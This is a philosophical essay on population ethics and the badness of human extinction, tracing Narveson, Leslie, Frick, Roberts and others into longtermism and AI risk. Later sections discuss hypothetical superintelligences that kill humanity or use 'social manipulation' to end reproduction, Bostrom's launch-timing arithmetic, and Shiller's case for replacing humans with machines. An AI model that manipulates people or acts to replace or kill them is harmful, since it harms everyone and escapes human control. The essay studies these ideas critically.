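Broome concludes that neutrality is false as a claim about which outcomes are better, though he allows that a version about what we ought to do might be defensible. Narveson's argument about duty could therefore survive, but his claim about the empty universe is hard to defend. This does not yet establish Leslie's view. If only one level of well-being is neutral, extinction is bad only if future lives would on the whole be above that level, and Broome does not know where it is. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, quotes him as saying that the badness of extinction is intuitively the most plausible answer but that "we still have a lot of work to do".

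### Frick's conditional reasons

In his 2014 thesis, Frick argues that most people who reject the total view have changed the wrong part of it. They restrict whose happiness counts, for instance to people who exist now, or to people who ever exist given what we actually do. Frick finds the second restriction, called actualism, in Narveson's work. He tests it on a choice between creating J, who will suffer agony for 25 years, and K, who will suffer it for 50. If we create J, only J's suffering counts, so we should have created K, and the reverse holds if we create K. Actualism therefore implies that either choice is wrong, although we should clearly create J.

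Building on the comparison with promises, Frick instead thinks we have reason to make people happy on condition that they exist. Like Narveson's conditional duties, this implies both halves of the procreation asymmetry. It also implies that Clare should wait, because the condition is that somebody exists, whoever it is. If one person will have a life worth 5 whatever we do, and we can add either a second person with a life worth 3 or a third with a life worth 5, Frick says it is better to add the third.

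But the outcome is not better *for* anyone, and Frick himself calls it "impersonally" better. So he keeps the asymmetry by giving up the person-affecting view on which Narveson based it.

Frick denies that a plausible neutrality has to avoid greediness. He prefers to treat outcomes such as A and C as on a par, the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for things that are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. If careers in law and music were on a par, for example, a slightly higher salary in law would not make it the better choice. In the same way, 2 extra units for one person need not make B better than A. That seems a fair answer to Broome's small case, but it is harder to accept for the catastrophe. If well-being were all that mattered, Frick would need some further reason to say that the catastrophe is worse than survival.

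### Roberts's answer to McMahan

In a 2024 paper that Roberts examines, McMahan argues that human extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. He uses Jonathan Glover's example of a pill that makes everyone alive as well off as possible but also infertile. In Roberts's numbers, people have 10 units of well-being each if they take the pill. If they don't, they have 8 each, and very many future people have 10 each. McMahan thinks taking the pill makes the outcome worse. Since the pill is better for everyone alive, he concludes that the outcome must be worse because of the people who will never live.

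Roberts concedes more to McMahan than Narveson would, since she accepts that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that a happy life benefits the person who has it. But she argues that a loss may count against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the outcome in which the child is born, but the happiness missed by a child who is never born doesn't count against the outcome in which that child never exists. Roberts argues that McMahan cannot assume this view is false without begging the question, though she does not claim to prove it.

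Her restricted neutrality also avoids the contradiction in Broome's first argument. If we could add the second person at 4, then adding her at 1 leaves her 3 units worse off than she could have been, in an outcome where she exists. So adding her at 1 is worse than either adding her at 4 or adding nobody, and those two options are equally good.

A drawback of Roberts's view is that whether it is bad to add someone at wellbeing level 1 depends on whether we could have added her at level 4. Parfit rejects a similar idea of Larry Temkin's because, he argues, the goodness of an outcome cannot depend on which other outcomes we could bring about. It is better if ten people are saved than if five are, whether or not anyone could save them. This objection counts against Roberts's ranking of outcomes, but not against a similar claim about which acts are permissible.

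McMahan also asks whether we may settle a distant planet where most people would have good lives and a few would have bad ones. If misery counts against settling it and happiness does not count in favour, we apparently must not. Roberts replies that we may, because settlement is a gamble worth taking for each possible person. But she ranks the settled planet, with its few miserable people, below the empty one. Any realistic human future will also contain some miserable people. If we apply the same ranking to Earth, we may keep humanity going, but extinction would be the better outcome, which is further from Leslie's view than neutrality would be.

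McMahan admits, in a passage that Roberts quotes, that his position has its own difficulty. If our reason to create a happy person is weak, so is our reason to create a happier person instead of a less happy one, and our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe. If our reason to create a happy person is strong, we will have a duty to have children far more often than most people accept.

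The part about extinction may be easier to escape than McMahan suggests. Suppose the benefit of being created counts for 1 per cent of an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway. A couple then have a reason worth half a unit to create a child with a life worth 50, and the burden of raising the child would easily outweigh it. A policy that secures 80 billion such lives has 40 billion units in its favour, which outweighs the 8 billion that the living would lose. But the discount also makes Clare's reason to wait very weak. Roberts asks whether we could make up for mistreating one child by creating twenty others. On these figures, creating a hundred new lives would make up for taking away everything good in one existing child's life, and few people would accept that.

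### Thornley's fission cases

Person-affecting views also have a strange implication when avoiding extinction would take only a trivial sacrifice. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes a case in which everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person endures the small pain of scratching a finger. Stricter person-affecting views forbid the scratch, and more lenient ones permit it but don't require it.

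Thornley's main argument is about people who split. If surgeons leave Anna alone, her life is worth 80. If they divide her brain between two copies of her body, her life before the operation is worth 70, and the lives of Lefty and Righty, who both continue her stream of consciousness, are worth 100 each. Defenders of a person-affecting view have to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people. If so, only Anna's figures count, and the view favours leaving her alone, by 80 to 70, although splitting seems much better for her. If not, the view must count the happiness of everyone who results from splitting.

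Counting everyone leads to the demands that make the total view unattractive. Suppose that human beings reproduced by splitting and could have a future of a hundred quadrillion good lives. A person-affecting view that adds up well-being, weighted by probability, would then require everyone alive to give up nearly everything good in their lives to improve the odds of that future by less than one in a million. Thornley finds this about as hard to accept as making the same sacrifice for strangers. If he is right, people object to the size of the sacrifice and the small chance that it will help, not to the beneficiaries being merely possible people.

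This is a good argument against anyone who holds a person-affecting view because the view demands less of them. It has less force against Narveson, who holds his because he thinks every duty must arise on someone's account. When Anna splits, the duty arises on Anna's account. Thornley admits that he has no further arguments for treating the two sacrifices alike, and Narveson could reasonably see a difference between a bad bet on one's own future and a duty to people who may never exist.

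### Preserving humanity for its own sake

Frick offers a reason to avoid extinction that does not depend on the value of extra happy lives. In *On the survival of humanity*, he argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. The right response to something valuable is sometimes to protect what exists rather than to produce as much of it as possible. People who value a language, for example, want it to survive but need not want more languages. Frick thinks we should likewise want humanity to continue. He grants that not everything valuable should be kept going, since nobody thinks a concert should go on for ever, but he thinks we should preserve valuable things that can last a long time if we look after them.

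This would explain why the thousand-year bargain is troubling even if humanity had only two centuries left. It would also give Frick a reason to call the catastrophe worse than survival, whatever he says about greediness. But it wouldn't give Leslie the reason he wanted to prefer a larger happy population, because a humanity of 8 million would preserve what Frick values about as well as one of 8 billion. Frick also leaves open how strong his reason is, so he cannot say whether it would justify giving up nine hundred years of life.

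Of these repairs, only Frick's reaches Leslie's conclusion without the premise that lives worth having are worth bringing about. Parfit's Wide Principle and the view on which created benefits count for 1 per cent both depend on a version of that premise. Roberts rejects the premise and does not reach the conclusion. Frick still needs Leslie's claim that there can be a loss without a loser, because nobody would be left to miss humanity. Narveson could answer, as he answered Smart, that this is a matter of taste. The comparison with languages will not settle this, since Narveson could say the same about languages.

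## What the dispute means for longtermism and for extinction by AI

Frick's reason for preserving humanity does not get stronger as the number of future people goes up, and longtermists usually want one that does. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including whether it contains people at all, is a leading moral priority of our time. The usual case for it starts from how many people could live in the future. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that about 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population and people lived to a hundred. Estimates that allow for space settlement and digital minds go as high as a 1 followed by 58 zeros. If each of those lives would make the world better, even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than almost anything else people could do with the same effort.

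That conclusion depends on Leslie's premise that lives worth having are worth bringing about, or something close to it. For Narveson, the 500 trillion are merely possible people, and since we have no reason to bring any one of them into existence, their number makes no difference.

Longtermists can try to make their case without being sure of the premise. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, describe an argument that anyone even somewhat convinced that future lives count should give them great weight, because there are so many. Someone who thinks it 1 per cent likely that Leslie is right would then treat 500 trillion possible lives like 5 trillion that definitely count, over 600 times the number of people now alive. This seems too quick, because adding up value across the two theories assumes that a life weighs the same in Leslie's as in Narveson's. It also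 means that this person's answer to nearly every question would depend on a view they are 99 per cent sure is false.

### Peace, 99 per cent dead and 100 per cent dead

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to think the opposite.

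With today's population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. If only people now alive count, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people count as well, the second step is more than 60,000 times as bad as the first. This assumes that the 80 million survivors rebuild and have that many descendants. If they died out within a century, the two wars would differ far less.

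Parfit had another reason for his answer. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes his remark that the highest achievements in fields such as art and science would come in future centuries. A reader who rejects Leslie's premise can still think the second war much worse for this reason.

It is hard to show how much Leslie influenced longtermists. Beard and Kaczmarek cite his 1996 book, along with later papers by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, for the claim that the value of future lives vastly outweighs the other bad effects of extinction. Bostrom (2009), a philosopher known for his work on catastrophic risk, cites the same book for its estimate of the risk of extinction, not for its ethics. Mogensen introduces the view that extinction matters because of the flourishing lives it would prevent with references to Kavka, Sikora,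 Parfit, Bostrom and Toby Ord, but not to Leslie. An essay in The New York Review of Books begins its account with the journalist Jonathan Schell, who called the self-destruction of our species "a death in the cradle", and then turns to Parfit. Leslie was early to hold that extinction matters because of the lives it would prevent, and he defended the view at length, but these citations don't show that longtermists got it from him.

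### Torres's three kinds of view

The philosopher Émile Torres proposed a classification in 2025 that shows where Leslie and Narveson stand. It starts from the view, which nearly everyone accepts, that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres then separates *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the later state in which there are no humans. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead, where someone can dread the first without minding the second.

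On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only because of what happens while humanity is going extinct, so an extinction that harmed nobody would not be bad. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad, because of the happiness, art, science or moral agency that will never exist. On a pro-extinctionist view, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, although most people who think so would condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

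Torres illustrates this with a graph of a catastrophe in which more and more people die. All three camps agree that the catastrophe gets worse as the death toll rises, but they disagree about what happens when it reaches 100 per cent. Equivalence theorists think the badness levels off, further-loss theorists think it jumps, and pro-extinctionists think it begins to fall.

Torres places Narveson among the equivalence theorists, citing the 1967 article. The label fits that article better than it fits what Narveson wrote in 2017, when he granted that good lives are a good thing. Leslie's argument belongs with the further-loss views.

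In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns used T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to defend an equivalence view. Under contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if the extinction had no bad effects on existing people against their will. Beard and Kaczmarek object that she counts only burdens, although people also have an interest in benefits. They argue that in the outcome where a person exists and is glad to be alive, that person has a reason to reject a principle that would have kept them from existing. This reply uses Parfit's idea of an existential benefit, and it fails if Roberts is right that a loss counts against an outcome only when the person who suffers it exists in that outcome.

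### Extinction by a superintelligence

Torres applies the classification to a scenario in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, ends humanity. Torres doubts this is likely and uses the scenario only to test the ethics.

In one version the machine attacks with drones or engineered pathogens. An equivalence theorist thinks this would be about as bad as anything could be, since it would kill more than 8 billion people. Torres, who mostly holds this view, adds that the victims would suffer in a way victims of other disasters don't, because they would know that their friends, their families and everyone else who might have remembered them were dying too. In another version the machine kills everyone instantly and without warning. Whether that is bad on an equivalence view depends on whether death harms the person who dies. Epicurus thought it didn't, but most people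 disagree.

In a third version, the machine persuades everyone to stop having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists would have no objection if the machine used good arguments and people were free to ignore them. Torres introduces the case by giving the machine a superhuman power of "social manipulation", which makes it hard to believe that these conditions would be met. Narveson allows one possible duty to have children, for the sake of an ageing last generation. Even that duty would lapse if the conditions were met and machines could look after those people.

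Further-loss theorists would also call the third version a disaster, and many of them think the loss of the future is far worse than even the most violent way of dying out. But they may disagree on what counts as extinction. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On definitions like these, a superintelligence could kill every human being without making "humanity" extinct. Pro-extinctionists would welcome the peaceful version. They would condemn the killing in the violent version but consider the world better once everyone had died.

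### What Narveson's view implies about AI risk

Suppose AI killed all 8 billion people now alive, and that each would otherwise have lived another 40 years. Together they would lose 320 billion years of life. Cutting the risk of this by one percentage point would save 3.2 billion years in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. That is equivalent to preventing 80 million of these deaths, more than the number of people who die in a year from all causes.

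Divided among everyone alive, 3.2 billion years is about five months each. If we simply add up gains and losses to the living, obtaining that one percentage point would be worth up to five months of everyone's life. If we also count Sagan's 500 trillion future people, at a hundred years each, the figure rises above 60,000 years per living person, so no sacrifice by the living would be too great.

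Whether future people count matters most when the risk is small. To cut the risk by one in a million, the living should each give up about 21 minutes of life if only they count, and more than six years if future people count too. But many people who worry about AI think the danger is much larger. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain. If either estimate is roughly right for people now alive, the person-affecting view already justifies great sacrifices to prevent it. Narveson objects to giving extinction extra weight for the sake of future lives, and his argument does not support letting AI kill people who are already alive.

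Narveson and Leslie disagree about an extinction that comes after everyone now alive has died. Suppose a company builds a system that will kill everybody in 150 years. The non-identity problem applies here too, because in time everyone alive would probably owe their existence to the decision to build the system. If their lives are worth living until it kills them, then on a strict person-affecting view there is no reason against building it.

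Equivalence theorists can avoid this result by counting suffering and early death no matter who the victims are. So Narveson's view, taken strictly, is narrower than the class Torres puts it in. Leslie would also count everyone who could have lived after the 150 years ended.

### How much risk to accept for the sake of the living

The disagreement is sharpest when the living stand to gain from taking a risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of existing people matter. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine.

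Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if superintelligence is launched successfully, medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97 per cent. This cut-off is high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the cut-off would be 33 per cent.

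Bostrom then allows for delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. About 170,000 people die every day in the meantime, so the best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save enough expected life to make up for that year's deaths. The table applies his basic formula to a few cases, treating all years of life as equally good.

| Risk of killing everyone if launched today | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year | Research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year |
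|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months, launch at 19% risk |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9 years, launch at 19% risk |
| 80% | Wait 14 years, launch at 69% risk | Wait 14 years, launch at 19% risk |

If progress is slow, launching at once is best under the formula even when the chance of killing everyone is one in two, because most of the people waiting would die before the risk fell very far. Someone who agrees with Leslie would keep waiting in every row. When the risk is 19 per cent, another year of the faster research would reduce it by almost two percentage points. With 500 trillion future lives at stake, that reduction would add more than 9 trillion lives in expectation, compared with the 62 million people who would die during the year. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they make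 extinction less likely.

Bostrom's more elaborate models account for better lives after a successful launch, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and reluctance to gamble with one's life. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, since researchers can learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing the work into secret or military programmes.

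He does not claim that this is the whole truth about ethics. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he left the impersonal analysis for later work, which "might never get done". A reply in the discussion of the paper, apparently also his, describes the person-affecting stance as one possible component of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's push for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, which is a reason to oppose haste that doesn't depend on the interests of unborn people.

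Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. On that reading, a launch with an even chance of killing everyone is no worse than one certain to kill exactly half. Parfit's comparison shows that this leaves out the future people whom extinction would prevent from existing. If the surviving half could rebuild, anyone on Leslie's side would strongly prefer the launch that was certain to kill half.

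Narveson has his own reasons to resist Bostrom's arithmetic. A patient consents to surgery, but most of the 8 billion people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence. In 2017 Narveson distinguished harming people from failing to benefit them. By that distinction, those who launch a superintelligence that kills everyone have harmed people who never agreed to the gamble, while those who hold back have only failed to give others a longer life. Bostrom gets his result by adding up expected years of life for existing people, and a person can reject that method and still deny that merely possible people count.

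### Replacing humanity with happier machines

Leslie's premises don't require the happy people of the future to be human. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that once we can design artificial creatures who have much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them.

Shiller assumes that we will be able to make conscious artificial minds, and to make them without our tendencies to age, to be cruel and to want what we cannot have. Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this takes comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who they will be. The defence of this premise starts from the widely accepted view that it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for our own gain, even if the people who suffered later owed their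 existence to our choice. If we must not make the future worse in such a case, Shiller sees no good reason to deny that we should make it better when we can do so with little sacrifice. Since land, energy and raw materials are limited, Shiller concludes that they should go to the creatures who can do most with them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines people having fewer children, or artificial ones, until humanity dies out gradually, in comfort and with company. We might keep a few small human communities for the sake of diversity. Shiller argues that this would be "the good and decent thing", but doesn't claim that we would be obliged to do it, and invites sceptics to treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

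In a note to his article, Shiller cites Leslie's *The need to generate happy people* and four other works for the idea that we have reason to produce as many people as possible at the highest levels of well-being. He mentions this idea as one possible explanation of our duties to the future but does not rely on it. On the opposing side, he cites Lenman (2002), who argues in *On becoming extinct* that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter when humanity disappears. Shiller uses this argument to support the claim that an earlier end would not be bad in itself.

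Leslie would probably not have welcomed the citation. In *The end is nigh*, an essay for Times Higher Education, Leslie (1996) described AI researchers who thought it might be good if computers replaced us all, since they could be happier and longer-lived as well as smarter. He suspected "bad philosophy", because it was far from clear that computers would ever be conscious and so have lives worth living. In 1999 he again listed "computers replacing humans entirely" among the threats to our survival.

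This is an objection to Shiller's assumption about machine consciousness. If the assumption is true, Leslie's premises support replacement, because the artificial lives would be worth having and there could be more of them. To oppose replacement, Leslie would need another reason to care that the future is human, such as Frick's claim that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

Narveson's view protects human beings better here. He holds that the happiness of artificial creatures who don't yet exist gives us no duty to make way for them, and he sees no reason why people who still want children should stop having them. The contrast is greater if the machines take over by force. Anyone who simply adds up well-being has to weigh the deaths of 8 billion people against the happiness of their killers' descendants, and enough happy machines would make the total positive. On Narveson's view, the happiness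 of machines that would not otherwise have existed cannot make up for killing anyone.

### How far theories of population value support survival

Leslie thought that bad ethical theories might help cause human extinction. Mogensen examined whether the main theories of population value imply that the world would be better if humanity survived, counting the welfare of animals and any other beings whose welfare matters. He found less support for survival than many people expect, though also less for extinction.

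Mogensen argues that the procreation asymmetry need not favour extinction, even though any future will contain some miserable people. Suppose one person has a life worth 5, and we add two people with lives worth 1 each. If adding good lives is neutral, the larger world is not worse. Now change the two added lives to −1 and 5. One person loses 2 and the other gains 4, so this third world is plausibly better than the second, and therefore not worse than the first. It differs from the first only by one bad life and one good one, so the good life has cancelled the bad one, through the greedy neutrality that Broome described. Roberts would not accept the argument, because on her restricted neutrality the second world is worse than the first if one of the added people could have had a life worth 5.

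The same greediness makes it hard to argue for survival, because added lives could also cancel any value in humanity's continuing. Someone who accepts both the asymmetry and Frick's argument may therefore be unable to conclude that survival is better overall. Mogensen also doubts that humanity is something we ought to conserve, given its record of cruelty. People worry that a superior AI might treat us as we have treated other species, and he points out that a conservationist has the same complaint against us.

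Other theories give mixed results. If inequality is bad and its badness adds up, it would in that respect be best if nobody else were born, since each generation adds people who are worse off than others through no fault of their own. If what matters is the average level of human achievement, a long and comfortable decline could be worse than an early end.

Leslie's premises favour survival only if enough future lives are worth having, and Mogensen also counts the lives of the animals that people affect. Parfit wrote, in the last book he published in his lifetime, that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Mogensen says this is a much weaker claim than that they will.
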